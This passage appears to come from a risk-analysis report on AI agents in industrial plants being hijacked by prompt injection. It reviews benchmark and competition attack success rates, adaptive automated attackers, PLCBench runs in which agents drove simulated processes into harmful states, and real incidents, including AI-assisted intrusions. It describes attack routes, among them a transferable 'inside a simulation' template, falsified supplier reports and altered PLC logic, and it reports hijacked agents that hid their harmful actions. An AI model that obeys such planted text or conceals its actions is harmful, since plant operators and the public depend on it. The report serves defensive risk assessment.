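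Competitors had some advantages over real attackers, because they could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew the exact action they had to trigger. But they were also more limited, because they could plant only one piece of text and couldn't follow up after the agent responded. Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-step attacks of this kind.

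The published rates also understate the risk to a plant in one respect, because they exclude most attacks that the agent's reply revealed. Whether or not their replies revealed it, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in 1–3% of cases, which for Opus 4.5 is several times the headline rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16%. Concealment matters in an office because a user who notices a wrong payment can try to reverse it. If an agent at a water treatment plant raises the chlorine dose and then admits it in the shift report, the overdosed water may already be on its way to customers.

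Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's capability, measured by a test of scientific reasoning, and its resistance to attack, and the link was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more than capability.

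Many of the attacks worked on models they were not written for. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models, while attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. Attackers used one template to convince the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes of wording, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who doesn't know which model a plant uses can therefore develop attacks against a robust model and have a fair chance of success against the rest.

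Plants that want to run a model on their own hardware, so that process data never leaves the site, would normally need an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. In the same rerun, 53% of the 2,679 attacks succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a large open-weight model, compared with 2.5% against Opus 4.5. Newer open models may do better, but a plant that moves its agent off the internet can't assume the agent will still resist attacks as well as the best commercial models do.

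### What repeated attempts add

An attacker seldom has to stop at one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose someone emails the water works a doctored supplier document every week for a year, and the maintenance agent reads all 52. The formula gives a 5% chance of at least one hijack at Fable 5.1's benchmark rate of 0.1% per attempt, and an 81% chance at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1%.

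Several tests report success rates for both one attempt and many, so the published results can be used to check the formula. Results for two older models extend the range of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for up to 100 attempts on that model, and VentureBeat gives results for up to 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 working in a graphical interface.

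| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, September benchmark | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, September benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
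| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula gives too high a figure in every row. Rounding could explain the difference for Fable 5.1, whose 0.1% may stand for anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, but not for GPT-5.6 Sol or for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts, so the attempts can't have been independent.

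A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 15.5% of the time in one scenario out of five and never in the other four. The average success rate is 3.1%, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. After 15 attempts in each scenario, an attacker has a 92% chance of at least one success in the vulnerable scenario and no chance in the others. The average is then 18%, close to the 20.0% that Gray Swan observed and far below the formula's 37.6%. More attempts would hardly raise it, because the attacker is already very likely to have succeeded in the only scenario where success is possible.

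Something similar probably happened with Opus 4.6. Its figure of 78.6% equals 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of graphical interfaces use 14 scenarios. If this test did too, attacks succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios and failed in all 200 attempts in the other three. Whenever some targets are easier to attack than others, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the attacker's chance of success, usually by more as the number of attempts grows.

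This is only partly good news for an operator, because the average doesn't show which kind of scenario a plant is in. If the plant's maintenance agent has a weak spot, its risk after 15 attempts is 92%, not 18%. Successful attacks also tend to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the Claude and GPT models they had first beaten, at least half succeeded. An attacker who finds text that works against one company's agent can send it to every other plant that uses the same product, with a much better chance of success than the first attempt had.

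Competitors kept finding attacks that worked until the competition ended. The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, even for the most robust models.

### The setting matters as much as the model

The Opus 4.6 figures, from February 2026, varied widely with the model's task. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attack attempts failed in a constrained coding environment, even without added safeguards. In the graphical interface, with extended reasoning turned on, the attack success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Added safeguards reduced it to 57.1%.

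Later results confirm that the setting matters, but they don't agree on which one is the most dangerous.

| Test | Coding | Tool use | Graphical interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, 13 models, per attempt | 2.5% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, within 200 attempts | 0% | – | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, benchmark, within 15 attempts | 0.3% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, automated attacker, per attempt | 9.3% | – | 0.07% |

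The order in the last row is the reverse of the one in February. Anthropic explains that its cyber filter passed about 95% of the coding requests to the older Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were on that model. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. The filter, meant to stop people from using the model to write cyberweapons, had left users more exposed to these attacks. A plant may therefore get answers from a different model than the one it tested. A request about network settings on a PLC could plausibly trigger the same filter, though nobody appears to have published a test of this.

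These settings correspond to different jobs in a plant. An agent that writes PLC code in an engineering program resembles the coding agents, and one that queries the historian through a set of fixed functions resembles the tool users. An agent may have to use a graphical interface for older SCADA software that other programs can't connect to, reading the operator screen and clicking on it as a person would. An assistant that an engineer has installed on a laptop might do the same. The benchmark result for Fable 5.1 suggests that fixed functions are safer than a graphical interface where both are available.

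### What zero successes prove

In July, Anthropic tested Opus 5 in a web browser against prompt injections planted in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded in the strongest configuration, auto mode, in which one program inspects incoming text for injections and another blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described the result as a possible turning point, but noted that OpenAI had admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

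The zero belongs to the model and its safeguards together. With the safeguards off, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Even for the full system, a clean record over 129 trials leaves room for a rate well above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out a rate if it would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a handy approximation, often called the rule of three:

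highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 129 scenarios this is 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. Counting all 1,290 attempts would give 0.23%, but ten attempts at one scenario are much less informative than one attempt at each of ten scenarios, so 2.3% is the more cautious figure.

Under the rule, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a successful attack to show that the success rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one attack succeeds, the tester needs about 47,000. Participants in the competition, one of the largest exercises of its kind, made around 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5. Even if all of them had failed, the results would have shown at best that the rate was below 1 in 4,000. Whether a plant needs rates as low as these depends on how much harm a hijacked agent could do there.

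The bound also covers only attacks like those in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case where it was far too low for a different kind of attack. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. By the rule of three, no successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a rate of up to 4.2%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that product and succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time in a small sample. The firm's result was correct for the attacks it tried, but Rehberger never asked the agent to do anything harmful, so the 72 scenarios did not represent his attack.

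### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look safer than it is, because whoever wrote the attacks had not seen the defence. A real attacker can adapt by studying the defence and trying something else when an attempt fails. Dziemian and colleagues note that recent adaptive attacks have easily beaten defences whose developers had reported an attack success rate of zero. Anthropic's *System Card* also warns that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security".

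Gray Swan's benchmark has this weakness too, and the choice of models makes it more serious. Competitors tailor their attacks to the models in the competition, so those models later do worse on the benchmark than models that were not in it. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic's September figures leave out every model that was a recent target. As a result, the figures for the remaining models, including the 1.0% attack success rate for Fable 5.1, come from attacks that people wrote for other models.

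Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, is closer to a real opponent. It combines search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and ideas from human hackers to improve its attacks. Gray Swan trained it on the 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the newer ones. In July, it succeeded in 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5. By September, Gray Swan had trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, without the added injection defences, it succeeded against Opus 5 in 90.93% of attempts and at least once in every scenario.

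Part of that increase came from changes in the test conditions. The cyber filter was now passing some requests to Opus 4.8, and Gray Swan had corrected an error in the settings for some earlier runs. Under the new conditions, the older attacker's success rate against Opus 5 also rose, to 2.68%. But the stronger attacker reached 90.93% in the same set of results, and Anthropic confirms that it hijacked Opus 5 as well as Opus 4.8.

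The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, all of them on requests that the filter had passed to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack, which by the rule of three puts its own rate below about 0.1% for attacks of this type. Those requests may have been the easier ones, since the filter had already removed any that looked like hacking. The added defence that inspects incoming text lowered the rate for the whole system to 12.80%, the lowest of any model in the test, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

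Anthropic considers this test "highly permissive". The attacker trained on the same scenarios it was tested on and had 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. Both differences matter somewhat in a plant. An outsider would not know the plant's tag names or how its work orders are worded, and 200 strange service reports from one contractor would attract attention.

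Industrial products are often uniform enough for an attacker to practise on a copy. Siemens, for example, sells its coding agent to anyone who buys the engineering software, so an attacker can set up a copy, test attacks on it as often as necessary and send the plant only the text that worked. The plant's operators would see one attempt. A former contractor may also know the plant's tag names. For such attackers, the success rate after 200 attempts is a better guide than the rate after one, with some allowance for differences between the copy and the real site.

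OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) also reports that fixed tests could no longer reveal much, because the company's latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI therefore trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses before release, which should make future models harder to hijack. GPT-Red also shows that a developer with enough computing power can automate the search for attacks, and Shade suggests that a security firm can too.

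Attacks still succeed against newer models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that turns real-world attacks into long office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from alarming results, but a successful attack is easier to check than a claim that a model is safe.

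### The missing figures for plants

The competition's scenarios covered online shopping, healthcare, finance, home automation and software development, but none asked an agent to program a PLC or help run an industrial plant. The closest was probably home automation, where one competitor tried to make an agent operate a garage door. The benchmark that followed tests for leaked private data, destroyed data, compromised systems and unwanted payments. Someone could build a similar test for a plant, with a simulated PLC and a set of false service reports, but the published rates don't include one.

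Existing attack success rates could overstate or understate the risk at a plant. A plant agent with a few narrow tools gives an attacker fewer harmful actions to aim for than a general coding agent does. But attackers in the competition aimed for separate actions that a user would clearly not want, such as adding a back door to a program. At the water works, the harmful action may be the one the engineer requested, updating the tank strength, but with the wrong number. In Watson and colleagues' tests, a Claude Sonnet model accepted 45% of false corrections, far above any benchmark rate for a recent Claude model.

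Plants may also use smaller models than the ones tested. Honeywell's control-room platform does, and the benchmark results don't show how well its model would resist Gray Swan's attacks.

An operator can measure the success rate of attacks on its own agent by testing a copy that can't reach the equipment. If every test attack fails, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on that rate, based on the number of attempts. If the works wrote 300 different false reports and its agent resisted them all, the success rate for reports of that kind would probably be below 1%. An attacker using a different approach could still succeed much more often, as Rehberger did.

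## From a hijacked agent to a damaged process

Hijacking an agent is only half of an attack on a plant. The agent must then change something physical and keep it changed long enough to do harm. At the example water works, the PLC could accept any of these three commands and the water would still get its normal dose:

- The agent changes a value that plays no part in dosing, such as a count of pump hours that only a monthly report uses.
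- The agent writes a pump rate of 20 litres an hour into the PLC's memory. On the next scan, milliseconds later, the PLC calculates its own rate of 4.4 and writes it over the agent's.
- The agent changes the stored tank strength from 125 grams per litre to 110. The formula now gives 4.5 litres an hour instead of 4, the analyser reads slightly high, and the correction brings the pump back to 4.4.

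The last command fails only because the change is small. If the stored strength were 25, the fourfold overdose would last until the safety instrumented system cut power to the pump. Cutting power also carries a risk, because the works would then send out water with no added chlorine until someone restarted the pump.

### What PLCBench measured

PLCBench, published by Zhou and colleagues in August 2026, measures how often an AI agent gets from an accepted command to a lasting physical effect. They used four commercial PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, and four simulated processes. A computer calculated how each tank would fill or heat up, sent the sensor readings to the PLC and applied the PLC's outputs.

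Each agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and some live readings, but no information about the PLC's protocol, variable names or control program. It could take up to 100 actions within one hour. A run counted as a success only if the simulation's record showed the harmful condition lasting 30 consecutive seconds, whatever the agent reported. Refusals counted as failures.

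Five models had three tries at each of the 16 combinations of controller and process, which makes 240 runs.

| Stage | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's control service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the PLC | 142 |
| Made a change that the PLC accepted | 141 |
| Changed a value that the control loop uses | 137 |
| Held the process in a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

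The agents succeeded in 75 runs, or 31%. In 98 runs they never got a valid reading from the PLC, and in 62 they changed a relevant value but could not sustain the effect. In the other five, they got a valid reading but did not change a relevant value.

Nearly all the early failures involved two of the controllers. Every run against the Siemens PLC obtained valid data, as did 58 of the 60 against the Schneider. Only 12 of 60 runs succeeded against each of the Beckhoff and the Mitsubishi, all using GPT 5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. Unusual protocols may have offered some protection. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the four controllers with a software PLC that used one common protocol, all 60 runs changed a relevant value. But they expect better models to overcome the difficulty of unfamiliar protocols.

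The later failures had more to do with the process itself.

| Process | Harmful condition | Protection in the control program | Successes among runs that changed a relevant value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tank | Level above 85% | Forces the level down from 90% | 25 of 34 |
| Heated process | Temperature above 130°C | Forces cooling above 135°C | 20 of 36 |
| Heated mixing tank | Level above 85% and temperature above 60°C | Adjusts inlet and drain at high level, but not the heater | 19 of 34 |
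| Four linked tanks | Third tank above 85%, fourth between 45% and 60% | Locks out when an upper tank passes 95% | 11 of 33 |

An agent that pushed the heated process too hard triggered the forced cooling and could lose the condition it was trying to hold. The linked tanks were even harder, because water sent to one tank affects the others. But in all four cases, the harmful condition began before the protection acted or involved a combination of values that the protection did not check. The example plant has a similar gap. Its safety system acts at 3 milligrams per litre, so it would not trip at a dose of 2.5, which is well over the operators' target.

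GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs. It succeeded at least once in each of the 16 combinations, but in all three tries for only nine of them. The other four models had between 5 and 15 successes each. DeepSeek V4 Pro could upset the process but had trouble controlling it, reaching the warning condition in 20 runs and the full harmful condition in five. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these totals probably understate what an attacker could do by December 2026.

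A success in PLCBench also does not amount to an accident. A tank that stays above 85% for half a minute has not overflowed. Zhou and colleagues did not model broken equipment, effects on the rest of a plant or operator intervention. The benchmark's protection was part of its control programs, whereas the example works has a separate safety system.

### Better readings helped the agents

Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 of the runs, this time also giving the agents intermediate physical values, the state of the control loop and short summaries of recent behaviour. The agents connected to the PLC in every run with or without this information, but the number of successes rose from 38 to 57 when they had it. Among runs that changed a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44% to 64%.

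This is awkward for operators, because rich process data is the main reason to install an operations agent. An agent that explains alarms needs the historian, the trends and the state of each control loop, and an attacker needs the same data to see whether a change is working. Zhou and colleagues recommend that access to detailed monitoring data not automatically include permission to write. This separation also has to hold across agents, because if a hijacked agent can read everything and pass its findings to another that can move a setpoint, the attacker can both observe the process and change it.

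### From the network's edge to moving equipment

Agents in PLCBench started with a direct connection to the controller. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, tested a longer route in an isolated OT laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that its AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and got from a compromised network perimeter to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The models were unfamiliar with these industrial systems and adapted when blocked. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, also reports that they manipulated physical equipment, which PLCBench only simulated.

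Eight out of eight is a striking result, but the test was so small that the true success rate in similar scenarios could be as low as about 69%, at 95% confidence. Booz Allen also sells security services, and the test took place in a laboratory rather than a plant with staff on duty around the clock. The result is still good evidence that a current model can complete the whole route from network edge to machinery.

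The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the office end of that route on a simulated corporate network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier ones, and its designers had not planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50 of computing.

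The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. Even so, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says organisations must reassess their resilience now. For a plant, the result mostly concerns the business network at levels 4 and 5. It weakens the assumption that an intruder will need weeks to get from there to the edge of the control network.

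AISI also has a simulated industrial control system named Cooling Tower. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in May 2026 a version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI has cautioned that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that setting off alerts carried no penalty.

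Planning an attack is a separate skill, and the results there are more mixed. Frenos, a security company, gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to an objective. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also placed at the frontier managed only 18–32%. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36%. Frenos used a fairly simple set-up to guide the models and thinks a better one would have raised the scores.

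Sabin adds that even a failed attack can disrupt an industrial network, because old equipment may react badly to unexpected traffic. In 40 of PLCBench's 165 unsuccessful runs, the agent still held the process in a warning condition for at least five seconds.

### What an operator's own agent could do

All these tests involve an attacker's agent. The testers told it to attack, gave it suitable tools and left it alone. A hijacked agent belongs to the operator, and nobody appears to have measured how often one could cause lasting physical harm. The tests therefore suggest but do not show that a hijacked agent with a similar model and the same access should be able to do similar things.

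The operator's agent would start with credentials and a working connection, and it may also have the tag names, manuals and years of process history. Most of the early failures in PLCBench would therefore not apply to it. Of the 137 runs that got as far as changing a relevant value, 55% went on to succeed. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 40 such runs (95%), and the other four models in 37 of their 97 (38%). Stronger models were more likely to get that far, which could inflate the overall rate, but the rate was still 50% on the software PLC, where every run changed a relevant value.

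A plant can remove much of this advantage by limiting what its agent can do. PLCBench agents could write their own scripts and try one value after another, but an operator's agent might have only one tool, which moves a setpoint within fixed limits. GPT 5.5 typically needed 38 actions to produce its first lasting effect. Planted text has to guide the agent through all those steps without an attacker there to correct it, and every strange step gives an operator another chance to notice. An attacker who knows the plant needs far fewer steps. A former contractor could insert a single false tank strength, and the agents and the engineer would do the rest in their normal work.

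Coding agents pose a further risk that PLCBench did not cover. Its agents could change values in a running PLC but could not replace the control program. A hijacked coding agent could alter the program itself, for instance by removing the 20% cap on the chlorine correction or deleting the correction altogether. Once an engineer loaded the altered program, the PLC would run the attacker's logic, and its next scan would not undo the change.

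It would be unwise to rely on the process to absorb a bad command or on the attacker to pick the wrong register. If an agent can write a relevant value without approval, it is reasonable to start by assuming a 50% chance that a bad command will have a lasting effect. For the strongest models, the assumed chance should be much higher. The operator can reduce it by restricting what the agent may write.

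### The record from real plants

In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware against the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The security firm Mandiant reported that some of the safety controllers entered their safe state and shut the process down. The plant lost production, and the shutdown led investigators to the malware. Zhou and colleagues count Triton among the attacks in which compromised control or protection functions affected physical operations. The attack required specialists who understood one manufacturer's safety controllers, and AI may now make that kind of knowledge easier to acquire.

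Poland's energy sector suffered a broader attack on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's three national incident-response teams, compares the attacks to arson because the intruders wanted only to destroy. The intruders hit at least 30 wind and solar farms and damaged the controllers that grid operators use to supervise them. The operators lost remote control of the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. According to CERT Polska, the national grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped.

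The same intruders also attacked a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Suspicious activity there had begun months earlier. When the intruders tried to wipe the plant's computers, its security software blocked the malware.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that attackers had shut down the steam turbine and process-water treatment system at a smaller heating plant. The operators reacted quickly, the outage was short, and the 50,000 residents who depend on the plant kept their heating. The shutdown was the campaign's clearest physical effect, but the public did not learn of it for more than seven months. If a hijacked agent caused an incident of the same size today, people outside the plant might not hear of it until the middle of 2027.

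The intruders did not need an AI agent to get into the Polish wind and solar farms, because the sites allowed remote access without a second login factor and many devices still had default passwords. Part of the attack apparently ran from a script that worked through the devices in order and, if it failed on one, skipped the rest in that part of the network. The models in Booz Allen's laboratory adapted when something blocked them, so an attacker who used such a model might have damaged more equipment.

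An attacker used AI models against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in early 2026. The security firm Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files from a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies and asked Dragos to examine those from the utility. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and refine the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. Claude wrote most of the malicious software, including a 17,000-line program.

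The attack succeeded in the utility's office network but failed at the boundary of the control system. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. While surveying the office network, Claude found a server that connected that network to the control systems, identified it as important without being told, and selected it as a target. It then tried to guess the password in a large automated attack, but failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control systems.

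Dragos concludes that the models supplied no new techniques against industrial systems, and its investigations have not found autonomous AI that disrupts infrastructure. But the models did help an attacker without OT knowledge find the way towards OT faster. The laboratory results from the autumn are more alarming but don't contradict this, because they come from newer models and easier conditions. The Monterrey attack also shows how much can depend on an ordinary password. If the attacker had hijacked an agent that already held it, they would not have had to guess it.

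The most recent official warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, August 2026), describes attackers who use AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools to look for poorly protected Siemens controllers in the United States. The five agencies say the attackers have read and written data on PLCs, and judge that they aim to study the targets and prepare for later disruption. The targeted models include safety controllers, the type of equipment that Triton attacked.

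The advisory lists possible consequences, from spoiled products to injuries, but reports no physical effect. The agencies also say that AI has "dramatically" reduced the skill and time needed to write such scripts, but they give no figures. PLCBench offers some support for this claim. Its Siemens controller was an S7-300, one of the listed models, and agents that knew nothing about the set-up obtained valid data from it in all 60 runs.

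The agencies recommend that plants watch for connections from computers other than engineering workstations, changes outside maintenance hours and changes without a matching work order as signs of intrusion. These checks are sensible for catching an outsider, but a hijacked agent might pass them all. In the attack with the altered service report, the change to the chlorine dose comes from the works' own engineering workstation, during the working day, with a work order that the maintenance agent has filed.

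### What makes the harm worse

The same hijack can be a nuisance at one plant and a disaster at another, depending largely on whether people have time to react. If an agent opens the wrong valve on a large reservoir, the operators may have hours to notice the level falling, but a turbine can damage itself in seconds. At the example works, an operator who acts on the analyser's first high reading is already some minutes late. Agents also reduce the time an attacker needs. An operator who reviews an agent's actions at the end of an eight-hour shift could miss a 16-minute intrusion and everything that followed.

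Some damage can't be undone, such as a cracked turbine blade or unsafe water that people have already drunk. By contrast, an engineer can quickly restore a setpoint, and Zhou and colleagues' software reset the simulated tanks after every run. At some of the Polish substations, the attackers loaded corrupted firmware that made controllers restart endlessly, so the sites could not simply switch them back on. An agent that is allowed to update firmware can do more lasting damage than one that can only adjust a running process, even if the second agent works with more dangerous equipment.

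Damage also spreads to whoever depends on the plant. A day's lost production at a factory mainly hurts its owner, but a heating plant that fails in a snowstorm endangers everyone it serves, and a power cut can stop the pumps that supply water to a hospital. The harm also depends on whether there is a backup. The Polish grid could have done without 30 wind and solar farms because other power stations would have made up the difference, while a town with one waterworks has no such reserve.

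Finally, many plants may buy the same agent. In Poland, reused passwords may have helped the attackers get from one site to the next, since companies in the industry often set up the same accounts at several facilities. A shared agent could similarly link plants that have different owners and unconnected networks.

Suppose that 100 waterworks each have a 1% chance a year of a serious hijack. If the hijacks are independent, an average of one waterworks is hijacked each year, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is less than one in a million. If all 100 use the same agent and the same planted text works on every copy, the average is still one a year, but in any given year either none are hijacked or, with a 1% chance, all 100 are. Utilities usually lend each other staff and spare parts after an accident, but none would have any to lend if all 100 were hijacked at once.

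## How much exploitability a plant could tolerate

Every plant runs some risk of a serious accident because valves stick, sensors drift and operators misread screens. Process engineers have long had ways to calculate how much protection a plant needs against such faults. For an AI agent, they can use the same methods to calculate the highest chance of a hijack the plant could tolerate. That limit depends heavily on the other safeguards between the agent and the equipment.

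Two families of international standards provide scales for judging how much exploitability a plant could tolerate. IEC 61508 and its process-industry version, IEC 61511, grade protective functions by how rarely they fail, while IEC 62443 grades security by the strength of attacker a system must withstand.

### Safety integrity levels

A safety function is one specific protective action, such as cutting power to the dosing pump when chlorine exceeds 3 milligrams per litre. Its safety integrity level (SIL) is "a target probability of dangerous failure", according to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016). Most safety functions do nothing until the process passes a limit, so engineers use the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function doesn't work when the process needs it. One divided by that probability is the risk reduction factor. IEC (2003)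 sets out four bands in the first edition of IEC 61511:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose the dosing system at the example waterworks goes wrong once a year, and would overdose the water each time unless a safety function stopped it. A safety function at the weak end of SIL 2 would miss one overdose in 100, or one a century. At the weak end of SIL 4, it would miss one every 10,000 years. Under the standard, designers should avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because that performance is hard to reach and even harder to maintain over a plant's life.

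Other functions run continuously, and the standard rates them by dangerous failures per hour. For these functions, SIL 1 means between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in 100,000 hours.

### Security levels

The levels in IEC 62443 describe an attacker. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* summarizes them as follows:

| Security level | Attacker | Skills | Motivation | Resources |
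|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes a breach by mistake | None | None | One individual |
| 2 | Criminal or hacker | Generic | Low | One isolated individual |
| 3 | Activist or terrorist group | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate | A group of hackers |
| 4 | Nation state | Specific to industrial control systems | High | Teams from several disciplines |

The owner divides the plant into zones, which group equipment by risk, and conduits, which carry communication between zones. As IEC explains, the owner then assesses each zone and conduit and assigns it a target level.

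No formula turns a security level into a probability. Marszal and McGlone (2019), in *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity*, call SILs quantitative and security levels qualitative. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* adds that defining levels by the attacker's skill makes it hard to compare a cyber risk with a company's other risks, and that many companies grade by consequence instead. Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy headed by Marszal, describes an approach in a podcast in which level 2 might be enough if the worst outcome is a minor injury, while several deaths would call for level 3 or 4.

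AI agents also make it less reliable to rank attackers by skill. The person who falsified the service report at the example works had to know what hypochlorite is and how a contractor writes, but needed no control-system tools to get the false figure into the PLC. A zone built for level 2 attackers may therefore face consequences that its designers expected only from level 3 attackers.

### Attackers do not fail at random

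Years of records from similar valves give a fair estimate of how likely a worn valve is to fail, because when a valve sticks doesn't depend on what the rest of the plant is doing. A failure probability describes an attack less well, because the attacker can choose a moment when the plant is vulnerable.

A safety function with a 1% probability of failure is out of action for about 88 hours a year. Part of that time comes from faults that nobody, including the attacker, knows about. The rest comes from technicians switching the function off to test or repair it. At the example works, the maintenance agent reads the schedule for these shutdowns every day. A random overdose would seldom coincide with a shutdown, but an attacker who has seen the schedule can wait for one, when the function is certain to fail.

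The plant's hazard study may also help the attacker. It lists which combinations of failures lead to an explosion or a release, and Marszal calls it "an instruction manual for how to blow up your plant" in the wrong hands. Engineers wrote it assuming that the failures in each combination would rarely coincide, but an attacker can cause them at the same time.

Standards writers have only partly worked out how much exploitability a plant could tolerate. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 added a requirement for a security risk assessment that covers deliberate attacks on the safety system. Under IEC 62443, the initial assessment usually assumes that the attack succeeds, with a likelihood of 1, according to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021). A detailed assessment must then estimate the actual likelihood,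 but there is little data to base the estimate on.

*Cyber LOPA* (2020) shows how much precision such an estimate would need. It adds attack probabilities to layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the standard method for working out how much each barrier reduces a risk. According to the paper, these probabilities are debatable and the statistics are poor. The paper's results stay stable only if the error in each probability is around one in a thousand. By comparison, the benchmark rate for Claude Opus 5 changed by 28 in a thousand between July and September.

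A layer calculation for a hijacked agent is therefore useful for showing which barriers reduce the risk most and how far a better model could replace them, but not as a forecast.

### What counts as tolerable

The calculation needs a target level of risk. British regulators divide risk into three regions. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, explains them for chemical sites. The operator must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. A broadly acceptable risk needs little beyond good practice. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding protection until the cost of adding more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

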